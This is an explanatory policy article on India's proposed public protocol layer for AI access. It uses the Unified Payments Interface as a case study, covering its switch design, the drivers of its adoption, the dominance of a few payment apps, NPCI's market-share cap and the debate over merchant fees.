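# A public protocol layer for AI access and the lessons of India's digital public infrastructure

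## What a public protocol layer is and what is proposed for AI

A public protocol layer for AI is a shared set of technical rules, and the systems that enforce them, that would let any application use any AI model. In some versions the rules would also cover AI agents, which are programs that take actions on a person's behalf, such as buying something. The rules would let those agents prove whom they act for. Much of the push for the idea comes from India, where government and engineers have already built shared national systems for identity, payments and data. In February 2026 India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced work on an AI counterpart to the country's payment system, a common structure on which many models could run, according to Deccan Chronicle's *After UPI Success, India Plans Public Digital Infrastructure for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

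### Protocols and platforms

A protocol is a set of instructions and standards that anyone can use to build compatible software. Email, for example, uses a published standard called the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. When someone with a Gmail address writes to a friend who uses Proton Mail, Google's server looks up which computer receives mail for the friend's address, connects to it, and hands over the message in the format the standard specifies. Google and Proton need no contract with each other to do this.

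A platform can do much the same job for the user, but one company controls all of it. For most of WhatsApp's history, its users could write only to other WhatsApp users, through the app and servers of its owner, Meta. Anyone who left lost that way of reaching the people who stayed. Mike Masnick's *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019), an essay on how to reduce the power of the large social networks, treats this as the key difference between platforms and protocols. A person who gives up Gmail can still email everyone they know, so Google has a reason to treat its users well, and a small email company can start up without first winning over its customers' friends.

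Masnick describes the difference between the two as a spectrum, and WhatsApp has recently moved toward the open end. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which targets the largest technology companies, requires Meta to let WhatsApp users in Europe exchange messages with people on other apps. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) names two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, as the first to connect. WhatsApp users have to opt in, the feature covers only the European region, group chats will come later, and outside apps must match WhatsApp's level of encryption. Meta worked on the arrangement with messaging services and the European Commission for more than three years, which suggests that opening an existing closed system is slow.

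Masnick argues that platforms won out over protocols, despite protocols' benefits to users, because they were more profitable and could change faster. Hardly anyone made a profit from Usenet, the discussion network of the early internet, and every change to its protocol needed agreement from many parties. Reddit does a similar job, but it is a single company whose engineers can change whatever they like. A *public* protocol layer is one way around this problem. A government or government-backed body pays for the rules and keeps them current. Often it also runs the central systems, so the comparison with email can be misleading, because India's payment system has a central operator and email doesn't.

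### Digital public infrastructure

Governments call such layers digital public infrastructure, or DPI. The usual definition comes from an August 2023 meeting in Bengaluru of digital economy ministers from the G20 group of large economies. The G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Summary* (2023) describes DPI as "a set of shared digital systems" that should be secure and interoperable, meaning that different organisations' software can work together. These systems can use open standards, should give equitable access to public or private services "at societal scale", and operate under the applicable law and "enabling rules". The ministers wanted them to promote competition and respect human rights, among other aims.

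The words "should" and "can" matter here. A system with secret source code may qualify, since the framework that the G20 (2023) attached to the document allows proprietary software. The state doesn't have to own the system either, because "public" can refer to public benefit and access, with oversight by public authorities. The framework is voluntary, and Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) point out in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* that India itself has no statute that defines DPI.

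The ministers listed digital identity, digital payments and data sharing with consent as basic kinds of DPI. India has a large system for each, and a fourth for commerce.

**Aadhaar** is the identity system. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a public body with its own statute, gives each resident a number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. When an approved organisation asks, UIDAI checks whether a person matches the number. UIDAI had generated more than 1.44 billion numbers by March 2026, and organisations ran over 27 billion checks in 2024–25, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026).

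**The Unified Payments Interface (UPI)** moves money instantly between accounts at different banks, whichever payment apps the payer and recipient use. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company whose shareholders are mainly banks, runs it under the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Indians made 22.35 billion UPI payments in April 2026, a monthly record at the time, according to Policy Circle's *Digital public infrastructure* (2026).

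**Account Aggregators** transfer a customer's financial records, such as bank statements, from the institution that holds them to one the customer chooses, such as a lender. They are private companies licensed by the Reserve Bank. Anyone may read the technical specifications, but only licensed participants can connect to the live network, according to *Governance, Openness and Security of Digital Public Infrastructure in India* (Trikanad, Katira and colleagues, 2026).

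Since 2022, the **Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC)** has let buyers using one shopping app buy from sellers listed on another. Another non-profit company with state backing runs it. In December 2025, the Press Information Bureau counted about 116,000 retail sellers on the network, in more than 630 cities and towns.

### The parts of a protocol layer

These systems do very different things, but the same few parts recur, and an AI layer would need most of them too.

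| Part | What it does | In India | In a layer for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Sets out what each message must contain and what reply should follow | UPI's message formats | One request format for all models |
| Switch or gateway | A switch passes each message on a network to the right participant; a gateway takes an application's request and forwards it to one of several AI models | NPCI's UPI switch | A common gateway between applications and models |
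| Registry | Lists who may take part, with their keys or addresses | The banks and apps that NPCI has admitted | Admitted models, applications and agents |
| Identity check | Confirms that a person or organisation is the one it claims to be | Aadhaar authentication | A check on the developer, the user or the agent |
| Apps on top | Give people something to use | Payment apps | Chatbots, reading tutors, advice lines for farmers |
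| Rule-setting body | Writes the rules, admits members and can remove them | UIDAI, NPCI | A ministry, a regulator or a company like NPCI |

A network can do without some of these. Email has no switch because providers' servers contact each other directly, and ONDC and the Account Aggregators also work without a central one. A registry is much harder to drop, because someone has to keep track of which address belongs to whom. Even email uses the internet's domain name system as its registry.

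*Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure* (Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma, 2025) uses a common analogy for how the layers fit together: the government lays a railway track, the shared software works like the signals, and the apps are the trains. The analogy is helpful, but it leaves out a major part of the system, the office that decides whose trains may run. In payments, that office is NPCI. It sets UPI's standards and transaction limits and decides who joins, and it also promotes its own payment app, BHIM, in competition with the apps it admits, as Rajkotwala and Jadhav describe.

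A system of this kind can be open in some parts and closed in others, so calling it "open" is unclear without saying which part is meant. UIDAI publishes documentation for Aadhaar's identity check, but only organisations that have signed an agreement with UIDAI can use the check, and the software behind it is closed. Trikanad and colleagues found that UPI's specifications used to be public but no longer are.

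### How an application uses an AI model today

Most applications with AI features send text over the internet to a model that another company runs, and pay for the answer. Suppose a small firm in Pune builds a tool that summarises contracts. The firm opens an account with a model company and receives a key, a secret string that works like a password for software. When a customer uploads a contract, the tool sends a request to the model company's address with the key, the name of the model, the firm's standing instructions and the text of the contract. The model company's servers check the key and the account's limits. Then they run the model, which is called inference (as opposed to training, which produces the model), and send back the summary with a count of the tokens used.

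Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, often a word or part of a word. Roughly 1,500 English words come to 2,048 tokens, though the ratio varies by model, according to Civilsdaily's *The next DPI*, a briefing for Indian civil service candidates. Everything in the request counts, including the standing instructions and any file that the software adds. Input and output usually have separate prices, so the bill for one request is:

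cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

At hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 15,000-word contract (about 20,480 tokens) would cost 4.1 cents to read, and a 750-word summary (about 1,024 tokens) would cost another cent. The firm would pay about five cents per contract. The model company adds up the requests and charges the firm's account.

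Under this arrangement each model company is already a point of control, a part of a system whose operator can refuse, watch or set terms for everyone who must go through it. The company can cancel the firm's key, raise the price or retire the model, and it receives the text of every contract. The firm needs a second account and key to try a rival's model, and often has to rewrite some code because the request formats differ. It could also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but then it has to find the hardware or pay someone else to host the model.

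A common gateway would replace the separate connections with one. Under the proposed Unified Intelligence Interface, which Civilsdaily summarises, any application could call any model through a standard entry point, with shared rules for identity, consent, billing and safety. In the simplest version, the Pune firm would hold a single key and switch models by changing a name in its request. Its contracts would also pass through the gateway, whose operator could read them unless the design prevented it.

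So far the model only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. With an AI agent, software around the model reads the output, carries out a step such as searching a shop's catalogue, sends the result back to the model, and repeats this until the task is done. A single instruction to keep the kitchen stocked with rice and cooking oil might lead to dozens of model calls and several payments.

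The developer's key identifies whom the model company should charge for inference, but the shop needs to know whether a real customer stands behind the order and how much the agent may spend. An agent identity is a set of credentials that show which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits. The need for these credentials is practical. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reported that in September 2026 NPCI was preparing a protocol under which agents could make small UPI payments without the user's approval each time. Another Indian project, Avataar's *Unified AI Interface (UAI)*, proposes a decentralised network in which agents find each other and deal directly under limited permissions, with cryptographic receipts as a record.

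### Two claims about such a layer

Supporters of a public layer claim that it lets more firms compete. Nandan Nilekani, who led the Aadhaar project in its early years and co-founded the software company Infosys, uses digital payments as his evidence. His *How India Can Do for AI Adoption What UPI Did for Payments* (2026) credits the shared systems with reaching more than a billion people, and in the Financial Express (2026) he cites small banks that could offer digital payments because UPI already existed. David Menezes, a director at the EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit that builds public digital systems, wants shared data platforms for AI on which any startup or government department could build. In StratNewsGlobal's *From Aadhaar to AI*, he contrasts these platforms with proprietary tools controlled by a handful of companies.

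As with email, common rules make it easier for customers to leave, so suppliers have to work harder to keep them. They also make it easier for a newcomer to start, since it can reach everyone on the network without building its own. A new model company could start serving the Pune firm the day it entered the gateway's registry. This argument depends on the assumption that the difficulty of connecting is a large part of what protects today's leading model companies. If customers stay mainly because one company's models are better, a common request format will change much less.

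Critics claim that the same design creates a new point from which someone can block access, watch users or shut everything down. Rajkotwala and Jadhav illustrate the risk of blocking with NPCI, which controls admission to a network where it has its own product. On surveillance, Trikanad and colleagues studied six Indian systems and found that DPI ties people's behaviour to government-issued identifiers, links activity across services that used to be separate, and gathers data in central stores that state bodies can access under broad legal exemptions.

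Both camps could be right about the same system. Thousands of firms might enter a market through a shared gateway and then all depend on whoever runs it. In their chapter on competition in the volume by Srinivasan and colleagues, Anuradha Sharma and Basu Chandola credit DPI with opening markets to new businesses but warn that it could also produce new monopolies.

The worry about breakdowns concerns a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. Even the governments that promote DPI acknowledge this danger. In the document that defined DPI, the G20 ministers warned that a breach or incident at any one layer of the digital economy could disrupt everything connected to it.

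## How UPI routes a payment and why it was adopted

Supporters of a public layer for AI cite UPI more than any other system, usually for its size. UPI is easiest to understand by following one payment.

Suppose Asha owes her friend Ravi 400 rupees. Her account is at State Bank of India, but she pays with an app made by a technology company. That company isn't a bank, so it can't connect to UPI directly and has to go through a sponsoring bank, here Axis Bank. Axis belongs to the network and must make sure the app is secure, according to NPCI's list of members' duties. Ravi's account is at Canara Bank, and ICICI Bank sponsors the app he uses.

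The steps below follow an early edition of the network's rulebook, NPCI's *Unified Payments Interface Procedural Guidelines*.

1. Asha enters the amount and Ravi's UPI address, which looks like an email address, and confirms with her PIN.
2. The app passes the request to Axis Bank, which sends it to NPCI's switch.
3. The part of the address after the @ sign identifies ICICI Bank, so the switch sends ICICI a query. ICICI looks up the address in its own table and returns the details of Ravi's account at Canara Bank.
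4. The switch sends a debit request to State Bank, which checks the PIN, takes 400 rupees from Asha's account and confirms.
5. The switch sends a credit request to Canara Bank, which adds 400 rupees to Ravi's account and confirms.
6. The switch reports the result to the sponsoring banks, and the apps notify Asha and Ravi.

If one of the banks doesn't reply in time, NPCI treats the payment as declined, and any money taken from Asha's account has to go back.

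Ravi can spend the money straight away, although Canara Bank hasn't received it yet. NPCI adds up what each bank owes the others and settles the net amounts later, through the banks' accounts at the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). If State Bank's customers sent 500 million rupees in one settlement period and received 480 million, the bank would pay only the 20 million difference. Under the early rulebook, a bank that failed to meet its daily settlement more than twice in a month would lose its membership.

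Two banks check that Asha made the request. Axis Bank checks that it came from her phone, which it linked to her number when she signed up, and State Bank checks her PIN. The app has no access to the PIN, because Asha types it into NPCI software inside the app, which encrypts it so that only NPCI can decrypt it. NPCI's switch decrypts the PIN, encrypts it again so that only State Bank can read it, and sends it on. NPCI's systems therefore hold the PIN in readable form for a moment, though NPCI never holds Asha's money.

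The bank holds Asha's money, while the app collects her consent. *One switch, many businesses* (Goswami, 2026), an essay for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, describes this separation as part of UPI's technical design. It lets a software company offer payments without becoming a bank, and it lets Asha change apps without moving her savings. It also lets the app company see whom she pays, when and how much, even though the company never holds the 400 rupees.

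### Why there is one switch

Without a switch, State Bank would need its own connection to Canara Bank and to every other bank on the network. In a network of n members, each member needs n − 1 connections. Multiplying the two counts every link twice, once from each end, so the total is:

links = n(n − 1) / 2

Connecting 703 members, the figure Goswami uses, directly to one another would take 246,753 links, while connecting them through a central switch takes 703. The gap widens as the network grows. UPI had 756 banks by September 2026, according to Dataful's *Year and Month wise number of banks live on UPI*, and connecting them directly would take 285,390 links. Adding one more bank would then take another 756 links, compared with one through the switch.

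Email works without a hub, even though it has far more servers than UPI has banks, because its links require much less trust. A mail server that accepts a stranger's message risks some spam, but a bank that credits Ravi before it is paid relies on another bank to settle. Banks linked directly would need agreements with each other on settlement and disputes, as well as a technical connection.

This arithmetic favours a hub, but there could be more than one. Two switches could divide the banks between them and pass payments to each other over one extra link. Phone companies connect their networks in much the same way.

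Goswami argues that nobody will build a second switch anyway. A competent team could write the software in a year, but hundreds of banks would then have to build to the new specification, test it, staff a dispute desk for it and keep it running around the clock. Their customers would still reach only the accounts they can reach now. Most of a switch's costs are fixed, so splitting the traffic would also make each payment more expensive on both switches. Brazilian law allows only the central bank's own settlement system to clear payments on Pix, the country's instant payment network.

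A single switch gives its operator a lot of power over the banks. The early rulebook gave a member the right to written reasons and a hearing if NPCI removed it for breaking the rules. But another clause let NPCI end a bank's membership "at its sole discretion for any other reason whatsoever". A removed bank would have no other switch through which to offer UPI.

### The rivals that never got a licence

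The RBI once tried to create a competitor to NPCI. In February 2020 it published a draft scheme for a New Umbrella Entity, a company that would run retail payment systems as NPCI does, and issued the final rules that August. RBI's *Framework for authorisation of pan-India Umbrella Entity for Retail Payments* allowed the new company to make a profit, which NPCI can't. The company would need at least 5 billion rupees of paid-up capital, according to Conventus Law (2021). The final rules also added interoperability with NPCI to the scheme, according to *Framework for Authorisation of Pan-India Umbrella Entity for Retail Payments* by the law firm Trilegal. According to Entrackr, an Indian business news site, the RBI wanted to encourage competition and new ideas and to reduce the risk of relying so heavily on one operator.

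Six consortia applied for licences in 2021. Amazon, Google, Facebook, Reliance, the Tata group and several of India's largest private banks were involved. That August, Mint reported that the RBI had put the scheme on hold over data safety concerns, as the newspaper recalled in *Didn't get any good plan for NPCI rival* (2023). The RBI never issued a licence. In April 2023 T. Rabi Sankar, an RBI deputy governor, told reporters that none of the proposals was innovative. He said the RBI had not wanted anything "incremental or a substitute of existing ideas or technologies", as quoted in Fintech News Singapore's *Indian Central Bank Halts New Umbrella Entity Project Intended to Rival UPI*.

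Goswami takes this as proof that a second switch would be unprofitable, since the richest companies in the country considered the idea and dropped it. The news reports suggest otherwise. Six groups applied knowing the capital requirement, so they presumably expected some return, but the RBI found their plans inadequate.

The RBI's reason is also hard to reconcile with its own aims. If a second switch is meant to reduce dependence on the first, it must be able to replace it. By insisting on something new, the RBI gave up the protection that a plain copy would have offered. A second switch may well be uneconomic, but India has only one at least partly because the RBI rejected the others. A government that launches an AI gateway and expects competing gateways to follow could also end up with only one.

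### Ten years of growth

UPI began as a pilot with 21 banks in April 2016, and its users made 373 payments in the first month, according to ABS News Service's *Unified Payments Interface (UPI) Turns 10, Becomes World's Largest Real-Time Payments Platform* (2026). The banks put their apps on Google's app store that August. Growth was slow for the first year and then very fast.

| Year (April to March) | UPI payments | Growth on the year before |
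|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 17.8 million | First year |
| 2022–23 | 83.75 billion | Not shown |
| 2023–24 | 131.16 billion | 57% |
| 2024–25 | 185.87 billion | 42% |
| 2025–26 | 241.62 billion | 30% |

The first-year figure comes from Outlook Money's *10 Years of UPI*, the next three from NPCI, and the last from the government's factsheet, PIB's *UPI* (2026). In the years the table omits, UPI passed one billion payments a month in October 2019 and five billion in March 2022.

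UPI handled 24.51 billion transactions in August 2026. The monthly total peaked at 25.47 billion in October and was 24.72 billion in November, or about 824 million a day, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). At that rate, the network handles as many transactions in about half an hour as it did in its entire first year. But growth is still slowing, with November's total 21% higher than a year earlier.

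In the first half of 2026, UPI handled 86.7% of India's payments by number but only 9.6% by value, according to RBI figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes in H1* (2026). Most of the value, 68.3%, went through the RBI's own system for large transfers. The average UPI payment was 1,297 rupees, and 86% of the payments to merchants in 2025–26 were for less than 500 rupees. The payment totals include cheques and digital payments but not cash, so UPI's shares of them overstate how much of everyday spending it handles.

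UPI accounts for 93% of the growth in the number of non-cash payments in India between 2021 and 2025. RBI's *Payment System Report, December 2025* (2026) puts the total at 64.37 billion in 2021 and 268.19 billion in 2025, while UPI payments rose from 38.73 billion to 228.28 billion. The average amount has fallen a good deal, so many of these payments probably replaced cash. FXC Intelligence, a payments research firm, infers the same.

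### What payment records do for borrowers

A tea stall that takes only cash has little proof of its sales to show a lender, but one whose customers pay by phone builds up a dated record that is hard to fake. According to Goswami's summary of a 2026 Journal of Finance article by the economists Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng, using cashless payments made a firm more likely to be approved for a loan, lowered its interest rate and increased the amount it could borrow.

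The finding concerns cashless payments in general, and card payments also leave a record, so it is good evidence that payment data helps firms borrow but weaker evidence that India needed a public protocol to produce that data. The case for UPI is strongest for the smallest firms. Goswami notes that cards in India never caught on for purchases under 500 rupees, so a stall that sells 40-rupee tea would probably have no digital record without UPI.

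Sharma, the commentator whose article on UPI fees Goswami was answering, points out that loans for consumer durables such as fridges grew around ten times faster in the districts where UPI grew fastest. We shouldn't attribute all of that difference to UPI, because a district with rising incomes and improving phone coverage will probably see more UPI payments and more fridge loans, even if neither causes the other.

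Banks joined UPI at different times, which offers one way around the problem. Most people didn't choose their bank because it was about to join a payment network. If lending rose sooner in places where the main banks joined early than in otherwise similar places where they joined late, the result would be much harder to explain by incomes alone.

*Ten Years of UPI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that richer users have benefited more than poorer ones. It also warns that moving away from cash may exclude more women in families that share one phone.

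### The protocol's part and the state's part

India already had an instant payment system when UPI began. The Immediate Payment Service (IMPS), which NPCI also runs, moves money between banks at any hour. Both systems operated under the same national conditions, but between 2021 and 2025 IMPS grew only from 4.34 billion payments a year to 5.18 billion, while UPI grew nearly sixfold. The comparison is imperfect because people tend to use IMPS for larger transfers, some banks charge for it, and UPI must have taken some of its customers. Even so, the gap is hard to explain by lucky timing alone.

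Some of the difference comes from the protocol itself. Asha needs only a short address to pay Ravi, and she can use any app with any member bank. A new network has few people on it, but UPI's users could also pay people at many banks beyond the 21 that were members at launch. For these payments, the switch could send the credit through IMPS if the payer had the payee's account number or another identifier that IMPS could use.

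UPI's membership rules also helped its adoption. Banks joined gradually, from 44 in 2016–17 to 756 nine years later, according to The Week's *UPI transaction value exceeds Rs 314 lakh crore in FY26* (2026). That doesn't look like the result of a single order to join. Compulsion mattered more after a bank joined. Under the early rulebook, a bank could offer a UPI app only if it also opened its own customers' accounts to payments through the network. It could reserve the app for its own customers only if it left them free to use rival apps. A big bank therefore couldn't use UPI to win other banks' customers while keeping its own locked in. Such rules are formally part of the protocol, but they work only because NPCI can punish banks that ignore them.

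Government policy also contributed to UPI's adoption. UPI requires a bank account, and the share of Indian adults with one rose from 35% in 2011 to 78% in 2021, according to World Bank data cited by FXC Intelligence. A government programme that began in 2014 opened basic accounts on a vast scale, and Aadhaar made it cheaper for banks to verify applicants' identities. The government also abolished merchant fees on UPI from January 2020. UPI had already passed a billion payments a month by then, so this can't explain its initial growth, but it probably helped bring in small shops later.

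In November 2016, less than three months after UPI opened to the public, the government cancelled all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, about 86% of the country's cash by value. The cash shortage did not immediately lead to wide use of UPI, which handled only 17.8 million payments up to March 2017, about one for every 75 people in India. The totals don't rule out that the shortage had a slower effect by getting shopkeepers used to the idea of digital payment.

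Mobile data became cheap mostly because of a private company, Reliance Jio, which launched its network in September 2016 with free data. Prices across the industry then collapsed. UPI depended on cheap data more than its supporters tend to mention. It also works without internet access on basic phones, through a text-menu channel called USSD, but in 2022–23 that channel carried only 1.73 million of UPI's 83.75 billion payments, or about one in 48,000. Jio's launch, the public release of UPI and the cancelling of the notes all fell within about four months, so it is very hard to separate their effects using national figures.

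The most plausible explanation is that the state and cheap data gave hundreds of millions of people the means to pay by phone, and that the protocol is a large part of why they used UPI instead of IMPS or one company's closed wallet. The designers of an AI gateway could copy the protocol's common addresses, free choice of app and rules that stop a bank from locking in its customers. But a new message format for AI would not bring anything like what the state contributed, which included bank accounts, identity numbers, a ban on merchant fees and the cancellation of banknotes.

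## Why a few apps still dominate UPI, and who pays for the switch

Asha can pay Ravi with any UPI app, because every app reaches the same banks through the same switch. New apps can enter the market easily, but this hasn't made it very competitive. UPI already had more than 50 apps in 2021, according to NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021), and NPCI approved another 20 companies in 2024 alone, Outlook Business reported. Yet Indians make more than three-quarters of their UPI payments with just two apps, Google Pay and PhonePe, which belongs to the American retailer Walmart.

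### How concentrated the market is

| Period | PhonePe | Google Pay | Together | HHI from these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 44% | 35% | 79% | 3,160 |
| November 2024 | 47.8% | 37% | 84.8% | 3,650 |
| June 2025 | 46.5% | 35.6% | 82% | 3,420 |
| May 2026 | 46.2% | 32.7% | 78.9% | 3,200 |
| October 2026 | 45.1% | 31.9% | 77% | 3,050 |

These are shares of the number of payments, not of their value. The 2021 figures come from S&P Global (2021), those for November 2024 from Electronic Payments International, those for June 2025 from Business Standard, and those for May 2026 from Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site. The figures for the newest month come from Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026).

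The last column uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, a standard measure of concentration. To calculate it, square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. For November 2024, the two leaders alone give:

47.8² + 37² = 2,285 + 1,369 ≈ 3,650

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of firms' market shares, so small firms hardly affect it. The ten largest apps on Adda247's list for May 2026 give an HHI of about 3,285, and PhonePe and Google Pay account for all but about 80 points of it. Despite its dozens of apps, UPI is about as concentrated as a market split equally among three firms, which would score 3,333. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

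Even an HHI of 3,285 slightly understates the concentration. Walmart also owns most of the online shop Flipkart, whose payment app, super.money, ranked fifth in May. Counting PhonePe and super.money as one firm raises the HHI to about 3,450.

The two leading apps' combined share rose from 80% in 2021 to 86% in May 2024, then fell to 79% in May 2026, according to Outlook Business. Some of the rise came from Paytm, the third-largest app, which lost customers after the RBI stopped its affiliated bank from taking new deposits in early 2024. Paytm's share of payments fell from 14% in early 2021 to 7.9% in May 2026.

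The recent fall is better for competition because smaller apps made the gains. The share of payments made through apps outside the top three rose from 4.8% in January 2024 to 13% in May 2026. Super.money and Navi, an app from a lending company, together had 5.5% after about two years in business.

PhonePe's monthly payments grew by more than half between November 2024 and October 2026, even as its share slipped. It handled 7.4 billion payments in November 2024, according to Upadhyay, in *PhonePe, G-Pay lead UPI in Nov; Flipkart's super.money overtakes Amazon Pay*. Its 45.1% of October 2026's total comes to about 11.5 billion.

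### Why customers stay with two apps

PhonePe and Google Pay, both backed by rich owners, spent heavily on cashback in UPI's early years. That spending probably explains how they got ahead, but it is a weaker explanation for why they stayed ahead. UPI handled a little over two billion payments a month in late 2020 and handles about twelve times as many now, so most of today's payments come from growth after the two apps had taken the lead. People who joined later had never seen the early cashback offers, yet most of them seem to have chosen the same two apps.

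Apps can still gain customers by spending money, but only slowly. Entrackr's *August marks all-time high UPI transactions for PhonePe and Google Pay* suggests that discounts from new apps may explain why the top three lost market share in 2025. Navi and super.money, the most successful of the new apps, together have about a twentieth of the market.

WhatsApp had money and an enormous audience, but S&P Global noted in 2021 that it handled few payments. This was partly because NPCI limited how many people WhatsApp could sign up for payments. NPCI lifted that limit in December 2024, when it also postponed its market share cap, according to Inc42's *NPCI Extends Deadline For 30% Market Cap On UPI Apps Till 2026*. Nearly a year and a half later, WhatsApp still had only 0.65% of payments. NPCI's own app, BHIM, has only about 1%, even after growing fivefold over two years.

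Habit is a more convincing explanation. A customer can keep several UPI apps on one phone for free, which economists call multi-homing, but rarely has a reason to use more than one. When Asha buys tea, every app makes the payment in the same few seconds, using the same bank and PIN screen. The shared rules that make it easy to switch apps also make the apps so similar that she gains little by switching.

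Rivals do better where they can offer something different. Business Standard's *Big on UPI, behind on RuPay* (2026) reported that PhonePe and Google Pay lag behind Cred, Paytm and HDFC Bank on features for UPI payments with RuPay credit cards, which run on India's domestic card network. NPCI plans to give smaller apps some new features early or exclusively to help them attract users.

Shop equipment seems to explain little of the dominance of a few apps. Payment firms supply shops with printed QR codes and sound boxes, small speakers that announce each payment so the shopkeeper doesn't have to check a phone. But a customer can scan PhonePe's code with any UPI app, so the code on the counter doesn't determine which app she uses. Paytm did more than anyone to popularise the sound box in India, yet it has less than 8% of payments.

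The equipment probably matters more for the business of serving merchants, because the supplier earns rent on the device and sees the shop's takings, which helps it sell loans. That business is also concentrated. Yes Bank, a mid-sized private bank, received 41% of UPI payments, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026), probably because large payment firms run their merchants' accounts through it. State Bank of India was the biggest sending bank, with 28%.

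India has also banned merchant fees on UPI payments since January 2020, so banks and apps earn nothing from the merchant when a customer pays. In *Zero MDR for UPI no More (Maybe?)*, Manur (2026) blames the ban for much of the duopoly, because nobody can build a challenger on a business with no revenue. An app survives only if it has another source of money, such as loans, advertising or a wealthy parent company.

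The timing fits this explanation only in part. PhonePe and Google Pay already had 79% of payments within 18 months of the ban, which is very little time for a lack of revenue to weaken their rivals. Their share has also been falling since 2024, with the fee still at zero. The ban does seem to determine who can afford to challenge them. Navi lends money, super.money belongs to a shopping company, and Cred sells financial products to people with credit cards, so all three can use payments to find customers for something else. A startup that ran only a payment app, however good, would have no obvious way to cover its costs.

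### A cap that keeps moving

NPCI's main answer to concentration is a limit on size. In November 2020 it announced that no app that depends on a sponsoring bank could handle more than 30% of UPI payments. The limit applies over the previous three months on a rolling basis:

share = successful payments started in the app ÷ all successful UPI payments

NPCI counts each payment towards the payer's app. If a shop that uses Paytm sends Asha a payment request and she approves it in PhonePe, the payment counts for PhonePe alone. Refunds, cashback and payments to suppliers count towards the UPI total but not towards an app's own figure, which slightly lowers its official share.

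An app that reaches 25% gets a warning, and above 27% it has to show NPCI what it is doing to slow its growth. Above 30% it must stop signing up new customers, and the rules include a draft apology for it to send to people it turns away. Existing customers can keep making payments and can register again if they change phones. NPCI can grant an extendable exemption of up to six months, during which the app may accept up to half of its sign-up requests. If an app still doesn't comply, NPCI can penalise it or block its new users at the switch.

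NPCI expected an app's share to fall "naturally" once the app stopped taking new customers. PhonePe's share would fall slowly. If it signed up nobody and its existing customers made as many payments as they do now, its share would drop from 45.1% to the 30% limit once UPI had grown by half. At November's growth rate of 21% a year, that would take a little over two years. If those customers increased their payments by 10% a year, it would take more than four. Google Pay is much closer to the limit and could reach it within months.

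Neither company has had to try, because NPCI has postponed the deadline twice. The original deadline was the end of 2022. That December NPCI gave the apps two more years, though they had asked for five, according to Business Standard's *Growth restrictions*, an editorial that opposed any such cap. In December 2024 NPCI extended the deadline by another two years, to 31 December 2026. People familiar with the matter told Business Standard in late November 2026 that NPCI would probably defer it a third time, for a shorter period, but had not decided. It is also unclear whether NPCI will raise the limit.

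PhonePe objects to the idea. Sameer Nigam, its founder, argues that 450 million people use UPI and another 600 million have yet to join, so rivals have plenty of potential customers and nothing to stop them. His co-founder Rahul Chari adds that dependence on one app is "a solved engineering problem", because customers can replace any UPI app with another. That is true for one customer whose app stops working, but it is less reassuring if 45% of the country's payments have to move to other apps at once.

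The cap also has critics outside the company, including Manur, who calls it blunt and misconceived. It treats an app that grew by being better the same as one that grew by outspending its rivals, and new customers would have to use an app other than the one they wanted.

Full compliance might also achieve less than its supporters hope. The most concentrated market that the cap permits has three apps with 30% each and a fourth with 10%:

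3 × 30² + 10² = 2,800

That is about 485 points below the May 2026 figure and still 1,000 above the American threshold. The HHI could fall below 2,000 if PhonePe and Google Pay came down to 30% each and dozens of small apps shared the rest. But the cap doesn't determine which apps pick up the customers that the leaders turn away, and a third giant might take most of them.

### Who pays for a free payment

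A UPI payment is free for the customer and the shop, but somebody has to pay for the servers, the fraud checks and the staff who settle disputes. Goswami reports that in 2022 the RBI put the cost of processing an 800-rupee payment to a merchant at about two rupees, which covers the work of both banks, the app and NPCI. The switch accounts for very little of this, since forwarding one message costs a fraction of a paisa (one paisa is a hundredth of a rupee).

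With cards, the merchant covers these costs through a fee, which Indians call the merchant discount rate or MDR. If the fee is 1%, the shop keeps 99 rupees from a 100-rupee sale, and the banks and payment firms divide the other rupee. The 2020 ban removed that income for UPI and RuPay debit cards. In *Free or Fee-Based UPI?*, Rai, a former Comptroller and Auditor General of India, points out that the costs remained. Banks, payment firms and technology companies absorb them, and taxpayers contribute through government incentives.

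The government's contribution is small next to the cost. For 2024–25, the cabinet approved about 15 billion rupees to fund an incentive of 0.15% on payments of up to 2,000 rupees to small merchants. That is about eight paise for each of the 186 billion UPI payments made that year. A 200-rupee payment to a small shop would have earned the banks and apps 30 paise, against a cost of perhaps two rupees.

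On 4 August 2026 the finance minister introduced a bill to end the ban, the Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill. The lower house passed it two days later, and Parliament had approved it by mid-August. Manur explains that the bill, which doesn't set a fee, lets the government decide by executive order which kinds of payment stay exempt.

On 15 September, NPCI's steering committee for UPI chose a fee of 0.4% on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees. Business Standard's *Next phase for UPI* (2026), an editorial in favour of modest charges, puts the maximum fee at 300 rupees, which would apply to payments of 75,000 rupees or more. Railways, phone companies, insurers and fuel sellers would instead pay a flat five rupees, according to IANS's *NPCI defers UPI MDR rollout until after Diwali, fintech stocks rebound* (2026). Payments of any amount between people would stay free.

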